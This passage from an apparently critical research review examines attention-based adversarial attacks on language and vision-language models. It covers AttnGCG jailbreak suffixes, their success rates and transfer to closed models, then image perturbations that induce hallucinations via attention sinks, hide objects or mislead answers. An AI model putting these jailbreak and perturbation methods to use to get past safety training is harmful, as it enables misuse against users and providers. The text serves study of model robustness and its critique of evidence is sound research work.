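With 100 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7. A gain of 3 or 4 points on one model could therefore easily be due to chance. Even the largest gain, 12 points on Gemma-7B, has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +25 if we treat the two sets of results as independent. They are not quite independent, because both attacks were tested on the same requests. Comparing the attacks request by request could give a clearer answer, but that would require each attack's result on each request, not only the overall success rates.

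The evidence for AttnGCG is stronger across all seven models together. AttnGCG succeeded in 494 of 700 attempts and GCG in 450, and AttnGCG had the higher success rate on every model. If the two attacks were equally good, the same one would lead on all seven models in about one of 64 experiments. The true chance is higher, since the models were tested on the same 100 requests and several come from the same family. Still, a small average advantage for AttnGCG seems more likely than none.

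It is less clear whether that advantage comes from attention, because AttnGCG was also tuned more than GCG. Wang and colleagues set the weight of the attention term separately for each model, while GCG has no such setting. On Gemma-7B they report results for six weights, and the 75% in the main comparison is the highest of the six. Using the average of the six, about 70%, would reduce the gain from 12 points to 7. If they picked the weights for the other models in a similar way, those gains are probably too high as well.

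Both attacks ran for the same number of steps, but each step of AttnGCG took about a third longer, so GCG could have done more steps in the same time. More steps can raise the success rate considerably. On Llama-2-13B, GCG's success rate was 47% in the main comparison and 56% in the longer test, even though the longer test used a system prompt, which Wang and colleagues found made the Llama models harder to breach. That 9-point difference is subject to chance, but it is larger than what the attention term added on this model in either test. A fairer test would give both attacks the same amount of computation, as *Claudini* (2026) does when comparing more than 30 existing attacks on language models.

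### Less attention to the request

Wang and colleagues also measured how much attention the request received under different attacks, including two that don't use gradients to optimise a suffix. ICA puts examples of harmful questions and answers into the prompt, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for a persuasive prompt. The table compares the request's average attention score with the success rates on Llama-2-7B, as Wang and colleagues do in their argument.

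| Input | Attention score of the request | Success by GPT-4 test | Success by keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.0771 | 0% | 0% |
| Request with the unoptimised starting suffix | 0.0584 | – | – |
| ICA | 0.0536 | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0.0456 | 48% | 51% |
| AttnGCG | 0.0417 | 58% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0119 | 35% | 56% |

Adding a suffix lowered the score from 0.0771 to 0.0584 before any optimisation, because extra tokens receive some of the softmax weight whatever they contain. Optimising the suffix with AttnGCG lowered the score by a smaller amount, from 0.0584 to 0.0417. Ordinary GCG, which has no attention objective, produced about three quarters of that second drop, lowering the score to 0.0456.

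Wang and colleagues' own comparison of attacks makes it hard to accept their claim that the shift of attention is the key reason for a successful jailbreak. AutoDAN left the request with less than a third of the attention it received under AttnGCG, yet it succeeded less often. Their explanation is that very low attention to the request makes the reply more likely to be agreeable but also more likely to be irrelevant. This accounts for AutoDAN's large gap between the two tests, but not for its score on the keyword test, which is closer to measuring agreement. AutoDAN scored 56% there and AttnGCG 60%. The attacks also differ in many other ways. For instance, AutoDAN writes readable text and ICA supplies examples.

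Combining the methods gave higher success rates. Starting from AutoDAN's prompts, GCG reached 86% on Llama-2-7B and AttnGCG reached 91%. Starting from ICA's prompts, GCG reached 56% and AttnGCG 61%. The starting prompt mattered much more than the attention term, which added 5 points in both cases.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works on any request saves an attacker from optimising a new one each time. Wang and colleagues optimised a single suffix per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The average success rate by the GPT-4 test was 80.3% for GCG and 91.7% for AttnGCG. The gain was largest on Llama-3-8B, where the rate rose from 55% to 79%. On Llama-2-7B, the AttnGCG suffix worked on all 100 requests.

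These are the strongest results for the attention term, plausibly because a suffix that draws attention regardless of the request should depend less on any one request's wording. The target loss does not specifically favor such suffixes, since it rewards any suffix that works on the training requests.

However, all 100 results for a model depend on one suffix per attack, so the comparison on Llama-3-8B is between only two suffixes. The choice of test requests can't explain a gap as large as 24 points, but another run of either attack might have produced a much better or worse suffix. Wang and colleagues ran each attack ten times and kept the suffix with the highest keyword success on the training requests, because a run that fails on its first request yields a poor suffix. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures describe the best of ten runs rather than a typical one.

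This selection probably helps to explain the otherwise odd result that, on Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded with 87% of the requests when it used one suffix for all of them, but with only 48% when it optimised a suffix for each one. The change in procedure made a difference of 39 points, while the attention term added 13 points to the shared suffix's success rate.

### Closed models

Wang and colleagues note that someone with full access to an open chat model could often misuse its base model instead, which has had no safety training and so requires no suffix. The practical threat therefore depends largely on whether suffixes transfer to closed models. The researchers optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and sent them to four versions of GPT-3.5, one version of GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. The average success rate by the GPT-4 test was 42.7% for GCG and 45.5% for AttnGCG.

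GPT-3.5 accounts for most of both attacks' average success rates. GCG averaged 61% and AttnGCG about 65% on its four versions, compared with 6% and 7% on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro together. One version of GPT-3.5 complied almost every time under either attack, so it is of little use for comparing them.

The attack transferred even less to newer models:

| Target model | Suffix from | GCG | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
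| GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mixtral-8x7B | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage point here represents one request. The success rate of suffixes from Llama-2-7B on Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 15% to zero after Google updated the service in May 2024. Wang and colleagues consider success rates this low insufficient for comparing the two attacks. The low rates do show that an attention objective computed on Llama-2 or Mixtral was of little use against the better closed models of 2024, which are now long out of date.

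### When the adversarial tokens come first

Wang and colleagues always put the adversarial tokens at the end of the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared suffixes with prefixes by running ordinary GCG on five open models with 100 AdvBench requests. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% of requests against 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%).

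Eddoubi and colleagues then computed the same attention score as Wang and colleagues for the successful attacks, but in every layer instead of only the last. With suffixes, the adversarial tokens received more attention than the request in the later layers, which agrees with the earlier finding. With prefixes, the request kept most of the attention in most layers, although in some models the early layers gave more attention to the adversarial prefix. They conclude that the link between attention and success depends on where the tokens are, and that attention in the later layers alone gives an incomplete picture.

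The causal mask is a likely explanation. It prevents the request's tokens from attending to a suffix, so their keys and values are the same as they would be without it. The suffix can affect the reply only if later tokens attend to it, or to other tokens that have attended to it, so a successful suffix has to attract some attention. A prefix comes before the request and can influence the request's tokens in the early layers. The reply then picks up that influence indirectly by attending to the request, and the adversarial tokens themselves need little attention in the last layer.

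If this is right, the rise in attention that Wang and colleagues observed is partly due to where they put the tokens, and does not necessarily mean that attention to the request makes a model refuse. Attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens, is a better test of that than a correlation. Token position also matters for detection, because a defence that looks for unusually high attention to a few tokens in the later layers could catch a suffix but miss an equally effective prefix.

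## Images that create false attention sinks and hallucinated answers

AttnGCG raises the attention on tokens that the attacker typed. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that slightly alters a photograph to try to fix a multimodal model's attention on a token the model has just written, often a full stop or a comma. The goal is to cause hallucination, meaning fluent statements that don't match the image, such as a description of people who aren't there.

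The full stop in such an attack is meant to act as an attention sink. Most sinks form without any attacker, and many seem harmless.

### Where surplus attention goes

In a language model, the attention sink is usually the first token. The common explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the first token can take the surplus weight because all later tokens can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the causal mask also prevents the first token from receiving information from the others.

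*KVSmooth* (2026) cites a geometric explanation for attention sinks: the first token's key lies apart from the other keys and at a small angle to most queries. This arrangement arises from ordinary training, while Attention-Fool creates much the same one with a patch.

Experiments provide decent support for the idea that softmax causes attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks even in small models, but none in models of up to a billion parameters that used a sigmoid function without normalisation instead of softmax. Without normalisation, a head can give every token a low weight.

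A sink is harmless when its value vector is close to zero. The model adds each head's output to the token's existing representation, so a head that puts 90% of its weight on a near-zero value changes that representation very little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this helps by making the model less sensitive to changes in individual tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary for tasks in which the model should respond only to a particular trigger.

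### Sinks in the image and in the answer

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5 gives high attention weights to the same few image patches, mostly in the background, whether it is processing the word "knife" or "cup". They recognise these visual sinks by their hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens between layers. In the 7B model, the same two coordinates become very large in visual sinks and in the first token of the underlying language model. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if either coordinate is at least 20 times the root mean square of all the token's coordinates.

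Stopping text tokens from attending to the visual sinks barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens hurt it considerably. The sinks also contributed much less to the text tokens than other visual tokens did when each attention weight was multiplied by its value vector.

Visual sinks may still do harm by taking attention weight that a relevant patch could use. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) removed the most-attended tokens from heads dominated by sinks. The score on MME, a general benchmark for multimodal models, rose as the number of removed tokens increased from 2 to 10, then fell. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks to the other visual tokens in selected heads, and the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark fell from 51.0% to 45.1%. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer answer,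 so some heads either need their sinks or stop working when so much extra attention goes to the image.

This test would also miss some sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that LLaVA-7B inherits sinks from its vision encoder, and that these have outsized values in different coordinates. Each inherited sink received 1.13% of output tokens' attention on average, compared with 1.27% for each visual sink formed inside the language model and 0.15% for each ordinary visual token. The paper takes this as a sign that the encoder's sinks are important, but high attention is weak evidence of importance, given how little Kang and colleagues' sinks contributed.

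The attention sinks relevant to *Mirage in the Eyes* are tokens in the model's answer. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, found them by plotting attention as a grid, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. Some generated tokens, often full stops or quotation marks, show up as bright columns because nearly all later tokens attend to them. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a token holds a summary of the preceding text. As the answer grows, the model relies on these summaries and neglects the image, so it may add cars that aren't in the image because it has mentioned a road.

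They report that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of such a column, and that in descriptions of 5,000 images, hallucinations were more common where more summary tokens had come before. *SAGE* (2026) likewise finds that punctuation sinks frequently precede errors. These correlations are fairly weak evidence that sinks cause hallucinations. Captions are full of punctuation, so much correct text must also start within ten tokens of a possible sink. Later parts of an answer necessarily have more sinks before them, and by then the model may also be running out of visible things to describe.

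Results from text-only models suggest that a sink's value vector matters too. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) built a hallucination detector from attention to sinks in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors, although its inputs came only from attention weights.

### How the attack builds a sink

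Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data. They examined LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V, two collections of example answers written by GPT-4 models. The answers tend to describe the image first and then move on to summaries, trivial details and loose associations. CLIPScore, which measures how well a sentence matches an image by comparing their CLIP embeddings, drops after the first few sentences. Answers from models trained on this kind of data show the same drop, and sinks tend to appear where the score falls.

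In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of the sinks were punctuation, articles and similar tokens. Even so, the sinks' hidden states were more similar to the average hidden state of the whole input than other generated tokens' were. Wang and colleagues infer that a sink carries a compressed, partly misleading summary of the image and the prompt, though they present much of this account as a hypothesis.

The attacker needs full access to one open model, and repeats the following steps:

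1. The model describes the current version of the image.
2. In a layer near the output, the attacker averages the hidden states of all image and prompt tokens. The generated token whose hidden state is most similar to this average becomes the candidate sink.
3. The attacker computes an attention loss, which is high when the tokens after the candidate attend to it only weakly.
4. The attacker computes an embedding loss, which is high when the candidate's hidden state is too unlike the average from step 2.
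5. The attacker adjusts the pixels by projected gradient descent to lower the weighted sum of both losses.

As the answer changes over the rounds, the candidate can change too. For a photograph of a man eating cereal, the candidate was the word "items" in the first round and a punctuation mark by the eighteenth.

The attention loss is a cross-entropy. If we apply it directly to the attention weights, a later token that gives the candidate a weight of *a* adds −log *a* to the loss. This avoids the small gradients that hamper Patch-Fool. The slope of −log *a* with respect to the candidate's logit is −(1 − *a*). At a weight of 0.5%, that slope is about −0.995, while the slope of *a* itself is about 0.005, so the attacker gets a strong gradient even when later tokens barely attend to the candidate.

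The embedding loss is

L_emb = max(0, σ − cos(h, g))

where h is the candidate's hidden state, g is the average over the input, and σ is a threshold that Wang and colleagues chose from the similarity they saw in natural sinks. Once the similarity reaches σ, this loss is zero and stops pushing.

### Why the sink's value matters

Suppose one attention head affects whether the answer mentions a car. Positive outputs make a mention less likely, and negative outputs make it more likely. The image contains no car, so every image token has the value 1, and the rest of the attention goes to a sink.

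| Value of the sink | Output with 0.2 of the attention on the sink | Output with 0.8 of the attention on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

In this example, a sink that captures attention has no effect on the answer if its value is accurate. A sink whose value carries little information weakens the evidence from the image, which might cause an error if other heads favour a car. Only a sink with a misleading value makes the evidence support the wrong answer. Optimizing the attention loss alone could therefore produce a prominent column on the attention map but barely affect the answer. This is a reason to add a second loss that shapes the hidden state from which the model computes the value.

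However, the embedding loss rewards only similarity to the input as a whole, which a token could achieve by carrying accurate information about the image. Wang and colleagues cap the similarity at σ so that the summary stays incomplete, and rely on the incomplete summary being misleading. They mention an ablation for the balance between the two losses but report no results for either loss alone, so they support the need for both by argument rather than experiment.

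### Descriptions before and after

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee. On the clean image, InstructBLIP describes the dog in mid-air and places the scene at a swimming pool, surrounded by "at least 13 chairs and 10 benches". On the altered image, it describes the dog in almost the same words but places it in a stadium with a large audience, some seated and some standing. The second answer is as fluent as the first, and a reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt it.

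Wang and colleagues tested four open models this way (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra). They let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 2, 5 or 8. GPT-4 then judged each sentence of the description against human annotations of the image.

The paper compares the attack with random noise of the same strength. The table shows the change in the share of hallucinated sentences, in percentage points relative to the clean image, at a strength of 8/255. It covers three ways of choosing the next token: beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once; greedy search, which always picks the most likely token; and sampling, which draws at random from the more likely tokens.

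| Model | Beam: attack | Beam: noise | Greedy: attack | Greedy: noise | Sampling: attack | Sampling: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | +3.9 | −2.0 | +3.7 | −5.0 | +6.9 | −2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +5.5 | −2.2 | +7.9 | +0.7 | +7.6 | −4.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.5 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +0.9 | +7.3 | −0.8 |
| Shikra | +3.4 | −1.2 | +10.3 | +1.4 | +8.7 | −1.4 |

The attack increased hallucination in all twelve comparisons, by about 6 points on average, while random noise slightly reduced it overall. This is good evidence that the optimisation has an effect. The individual figures are much less reliable, and the tables give neither error margins nor the number of images. For example, with beam search and a limit of 2/255, random noise raised MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate by 5.2 points and the attack by only 3.3.

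The effect is also modest compared with how much these models hallucinate on clean images, where 45% to 68% of sentences counted as hallucinated, depending on the model and the decoding method. The paper's figure of "up to 75.74%" hallucinated words comes from LLaVA-1.5, which was already at 71.68% without the attack. In that case, the number of hallucinated words per description fell from 79 to 75 because the descriptions got shorter.

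GPT-4 may be too strict a judge, since it can mark an object as hallucinated just because the annotations omit it. Two human experts checked part of the results and also found more hallucinated sentences, but the increases were somewhat smaller. They found an increase of 5.1 points for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 7.9 by GPT-4's count, and 2.8 points for MiniGPT-4, compared with 3.0.

Wang and colleagues also tested the images on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require some general knowledge. Accuracy fell by at most 9 points in 40 of the 48 combinations of attacked model, source model and perturbation limit, and rose by up to 3 points in the other 8. The scores differ by multiples of a third of a point, which would fit a test of 100 questions, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

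### Transfer to other models

An image optimised on one open model often worked on the others. The headline increases of 10.90 points for hallucinated sentences and 12.74 for hallucinated words come from images built on LLaVA-1.5 and shown to Shikra. Images built on Shikra itself raised its rate of hallucinated sentences by only 4.9 points at the same limit.

LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra share a type of vision encoder, as do InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. In the beam-search results, the sentence rate rose by an average of 6.4 points when the source and target models had the same type of encoder and by 2.8 points when they did not. All four models use language models from the closely related LLaMA and Vicuna families, so the encoder seems to account for much of the difference.

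Wang and colleagues tested two closed models, which the abstract lists as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but the experiments used the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 and 5.32 percentage points, respectively. Both effects are small, the models are now well out of date, and the paper reports no random-noise baseline for either model.

### Performance against defences

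The researchers tried five existing methods for reducing hallucination. OPERA, the decoding method that Huang and colleagues built on their observation, lowers the score of candidate answers that show a bright column. The table gives the share of hallucinated sentences, with the attack at 8/255.

| Model | Defence | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None (beam search) | 59.6% | 65.1% |
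| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 50.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD (contrasts the output with that for a distorted image) | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Less is More (retrains the model to stop sooner) | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | None (beam search) | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | OPERA | 43.7% | 59.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction (retrains with misleading instructions) | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LURE (a second model revises the answer) | 48.6% | 60.0% |

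The attack raised hallucination under all of these defences. Wang and colleagues conclude that it broke them all, which is too strong for OPERA on LLaVA-1.5. With OPERA, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less under attack than it did on clean images with no defence, and OPERA reduced hallucination by about 9 points with or without the attack. On MiniGPT-4, the attack cut OPERA's benefit from 14 points to under 6. These comparisons are rough because each defence ran with its own default settings.

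A defence designed for this attack detects a sink and ends the answer before it. On InstructBLIP with clean images, the defence cut the average description from 103 words to 47 and the share of hallucinated words from 77% to 53%, but GPT-4's score for writing quality fell from 8.6 to 5.6. With attacked images at 8/255, the share of hallucinated words went back up to 70%.

### Errors that come before the sink

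Wang and colleagues show that attacked images produce both attention sinks and hallucinations, but not that the sinks cause the hallucinations, because none of their experiments changes the attention on a sink while keeping the image the same. Some of their results suggest that much of the damage doesn't come through the sinks.

In the breakfast example, the altered image eventually makes LLaVA-1.5 begin its answer with "The image features a woman". The paper counts "woman" as a hallucination. The sink at that point is a punctuation mark, but it comes after "woman", and a causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones, so the model must have got this wrong from the image itself.

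The early-stopping results also suggest that sinks are not the main cause of the hallucinations. If they were, ending the answer before the first sink should have weakened the attack, because no text would follow that sink. Yet on InstructBLIP the attack raised the share of hallucinated words by 17 points with this defence, compared with less than 1 point without it. The detector may have missed some sinks, however, since a bright column becomes visible only after several more tokens.

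A simpler explanation is that the perturbation corrupts the visual tokens, and the model misreads the picture from the start. That would fit with the finding that the attack transfers better between models with the same type of encoder, and that OPERA failed to reduce its effect on LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA failed because it recognises natural sinks better than induced ones, which is also possible. Their data are consistent with both explanations.

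A model can also hallucinate while attending to the image. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) perturbed images so that the tokens of the answer attend more to the image and less to the text. They optimised each image on one question about the objects in it, with "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target answer. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95.6% of other questions about the same images, compared with 39.6% for projected gradient descent without the attention objective.

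## Images that draw attention away from the content that matters

An attacker can try to make a model overlook a bus in a photograph by lowering the attention on the visual tokens that show it. Attention may drop because the perturbation has worsened the match between those tokens' keys and the model's queries, even though their values still describe the bus. It may also drop because the perturbation has damaged the tokens so badly that they contain little useful information.

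Suppose one attention head reads eight visual tokens, four of a bus and four of the sky. Each token holds a single number for how much it looks like a bus, which is 2 for the bus tokens and 0 for the sky tokens. The head uses this number as both the logit and the value.

| Change to the bus tokens | Attention on the bus | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 1.76 |
| Logit lowered from 2 to 1, value still 2 | 73% | 1.46 |
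| The number itself lowered from 2 to 1 | 73% | 0.73 |

The last two rows have the same attention map, but the output falls by only a sixth when the attacker lowers the logit alone, and by more than half when the attacker lowers the number used to compute both the logit and the value. The second attack targets features, and the attention changes as a result.

A patch elsewhere in the image can also draw attention away from an object. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports this effect in OpenVLA with a patch in the top left corner of the camera image. In the first layer of the language model, the words of the instruction attended mostly to the patch and far less to the robot arm and the objects it had to handle.

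### Hiding one object

The attack that targets an object's attention most directly has a benign purpose. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues want to let people hide private content in a photograph from a model while keeping the rest of the picture useful. The user marks a region R, and the attack changes the pixels to minimise the total attention that R receives in the early layers of the vision encoder:

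Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i Σ_{j∈R} A_ij

Here A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and the sum covers the chosen layers l, all heads h and all tokens i. This version targets only the attention, while a second version also shrinks the value vectors of the tokens in R.

The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the box around a labelled object as the region. The models detected all of these objects in the unaltered photographs. The attack cut detections by up to 98% and left the models' descriptions of the photographs otherwise similar. The main experiments put no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the 98% is not comparable with results for attacks limited to changes of a few steps on the 0–255 colour scale.

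It is also unclear how much low attention alone can hide. Attention heads only add to a token's existing vector, so the object's tokens keep their own content even if no other token attends to them. LLaVA-1.5 then passes those tokens to its language model. The tokens might still fail to combine into a recognisable object, since they can't attend much to one another either. But the perturbation may equally have altered the tokens' content.

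### An attack that needs neither label nor caption

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari attack vision encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which other systems build on. They try to move the encoder's attention away from whatever it attended to in the clean image, without choosing a particular object. The attacker therefore needs only the image and the encoder, and can use the same altered image against any system that relies on that encoder.

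Their attention loss compares the attention weights in the encoder's last layer before and after the attack. For each patch, it multiplies every original weight by the corresponding new weight and adds up the products. If a patch gives three other patches weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.54 when nothing changes and 0.18 when the attack reverses the order of the weights. Minimising this sum is designed to suppress attention to the patches that originally received the most, without specifying where that attention should go instead.

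An embedding loss pushes the encoder's output away from its output for the clean image, without using attention. (The formula as printed would keep the two outputs close, but the text describes pushing them apart.) Silva and colleagues tested each loss alone and both together, so theirs is one of the few papers in which attacks on attention can be compared with attacks on features.

The table shows one result per task. The perturbation limit was 2/255 for classification and retrieval and 8/255 for the other tasks. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human captions, and mean intersection over union measures how well predicted object outlines match the true ones. Lower scores on these two measures mean more damage.

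| Task and measure | No attack | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Both | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% (uses the label) |
| Finding the caption for an image, attack success | – | 89.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 94.1% (SGA, image only) |
| Captioning, CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.88 (SGA) |
| Segmentation, mean intersection over union | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.010 (built for the task) |
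| Depth estimation, error | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 (built for the task) |

The embedding loss did more damage in classification and retrieval, while the attention loss did more in captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the information each task needs, since a label depends on the image as a whole and a depth map depends on how its parts relate to one another.

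Another possible reason is that the attention loss leaves out the class token, which supplies the label. In the last layer, the class token's output depends on its own query, so how the patches attend to one another doesn't affect it. The 86% success rate in classification therefore can't come directly from the attention weights in the loss, and must come from the perturbation's effects on the class token's own attention or on the vectors it attends to. Segmentation and depth models, by contrast, use the patch tokens, whose attention the loss targets.

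The captioning result is the most relevant to multimodal language models. The researchers optimised 1,000 images on CLIP and gave them to BLIP-2, which uses a CLIP encoder. SGA, an attack that separates images from their matching texts, reduced CIDEr from 1.29 to 0.88. The embedding loss alone reduced it to 0.19, so most of the advantage over SGA doesn't depend on attacking attention. Replacing the embedding loss with the attention loss lowered the score further, to 0.08, which is decent evidence that an attention objective strengthens the attack here.

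The captions look more like the result of corrupted features than of a model attending to the wrong part of the scene. The published examples are photographs of food, two girls with donuts, and a skier, and the model captioned one of them "A bunch of grapes in a glass of water". If the attack had only moved attention from the main subject to the background, we would expect the caption to describe the background.

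The attack transferred poorly to other models. On Flickr30k, images optimised on CLIP made them miss the right caption in only 2% to 7% of cases, whichever loss the attacker used. SGA reached 11% at best. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems whose encoder the attacker can download.

### Phase, amplitude and edges

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Forbid Your Attention*, describe their attack as removing a model's "intrinsic focus" in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). An edge appears where the crests and troughs of many waves line up.

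Adding two waves in one dimension shows why phase matters more than amplitude for shape. The sum cos x + cos 2x has a peak of height 2 at x = 0, where the two crests meet. Halving the amplitude of the second wave lowers the peak to 1.5 but doesn't move it. Shifting the second wave by half its wavelength, which changes only its phase, reduces the sum at x = 0 to zero and creates two lower peaks, one about 76 degrees to each side.

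Liu and colleagues combined the phase of one photograph with the amplitude of another and asked four multimodal models about the result. The models' answers matched the photograph that supplied the phase in 86% to 89% of cases. Images that kept their phase also produced attention patterns much closer to the original ones (a similarity of 0.80 to 0.86) than images that kept only their amplitude (0.41 to 0.44). The models' internal representations changed in nearly the same way, with similarities of 0.85 to 0.89 when phase was kept and 0.38 to 0.43 when only amplitude was. The experiment confirms that both attention and internal representations depend on visible structure, but it can't separate the effect on one from the effect on the other.

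The attacker first sets all amplitudes to 1 and converts the phase back into an image, which leaves mostly edges. An edge filter then selects the top 20% of pixels, and the attacker may change only these, by at most 8/255 each. This limits the attack to pixels near edges but not to phase, because changing even one pixel generally alters both the phase and the amplitude of many waves.

The attacker then optimises three terms together. The task loss pushes the model towards a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. A pattern loss pushes the phase-only version of the image away from the original one. A phase loss should push the phase values themselves away from the originals, but as printed it has the wrong sign and rewards keeping them the same. The phase loss also multiplies a map of pixels by a map of frequencies of the same size, even though positions in the two maps mean different things.

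The last component is a learned prompt. The attacker adds trainable tokens to the user's question and trains them to make the model answer correctly despite the perturbation. The attacker then adjusts the image until the attack succeeds even with this prompt, and repeats both steps. The prompt is used only to optimize the image, and the attacker discards it afterward. The attack's success rate was 87.8% with the plain question and 89.7% with the learned prompt still in place.

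None of these terms includes an attention weight. Liu and colleagues write that the prompt guides the model's attention, but they train the prompt only on the model's answers and report no attention measurements on the attacked images. The "focus" in the title refers to the model's reliance on edges, so the attack targets features.

It performed well against five other attacks, with full access to six open models. On LLaVA-1.5, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer word for word in 90.0% of cases with ImageNet photographs, compared with 78.5% for VMA, the strongest of the five. The ablation shows where the gain came from:

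| Components of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss on the whole image | 54.5% | 47.2% |
| Task loss near edges only | 81.1% | 73.6% |
| Phase loss added | 78.3% | 70.1% |
| Pattern loss added | 85.3% | 76.8% |
| Learned prompt added | 90.0% | 86.5% |

Most of the gain came from restricting the attack to edges, which is odd because any perturbation near the edges is also a permitted perturbation of the whole image. A thorough search over the whole image should do at least as well, so the search in the first row probably stopped far short of the best result. No test used a random 20% of the pixels, so it is unclear whether the edges matter or whether any smaller search area would have helped. The phase loss reduced success in both models, as one would expect if it has the wrong sign in the code too.

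The results tables also call for some caution. For four of the six models, the attack's three scores on ImageNet are identical to those on a second dataset, DALLE. Twelve such matches are very unlikely with different images, so one set is probably a copying error. The scores on a third dataset, SVIT, do differ, and the attack's advantage over VMA on LLaVA-1.5 is about the same there (89.5% versus 77.1%).

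Liu and colleagues also report success rates of 49% to 57% on ImageNet for five closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, with up to 100 queries per image. The best earlier attack on each model reached 34% to 39%. They say little about how they adapted a method that needs gradients to models that return only text. They also list fine-tuning as a defence for Claude 3.5, which nobody could apply with access only to its text output. These results need replication before they can count as strong evidence.

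### Making the tokens more alike

At the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Li, Yang and colleagues presented the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack, or MABA, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. (*Forbid Your Attention* lists a baseline called MABA but cites an unrelated 2024 paper on backdoors for it.) The attacker optimises an image on CLIP, then tries it on other models without querying them beforehand. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it aims for any wrong description.

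One of the two parts of MABA's objective reduces the similarity between the embeddings of the image and its correct caption. Before comparing the embeddings, the attack passes both through a learned projection, which stands in for the unknown network that connects the encoder to the language model in the target model.

The second part, discriminative feature suppression, targets the tokens inside CLIP. The attack subtracts the average token vector from each token, leaving the differences between them. It then computes the singular values of the result, which measure how strongly the tokens vary along each main direction, and shrinks the ten largest. If the main difference in an image is between the bus and the sky, this makes their tokens more alike.

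Neither part of the objective contains attention weights, so MABA doesn't target attention directly. It may still lower the attention on an object, as in the last row of the bus example. When the tokens become more alike, so do their keys, and the softmax weight on the bus moves closer to the weight on the other tokens. Li and colleagues measured singular values rather than attention, so we can only guess whether this happens in practice.

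They tested the attack with a limit of 16/255 on 1,000 photographs. GPT-4o scored how well each caption agreed with the reference captions. The other scores are percentages of correct answers to questions about the images.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
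| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 |

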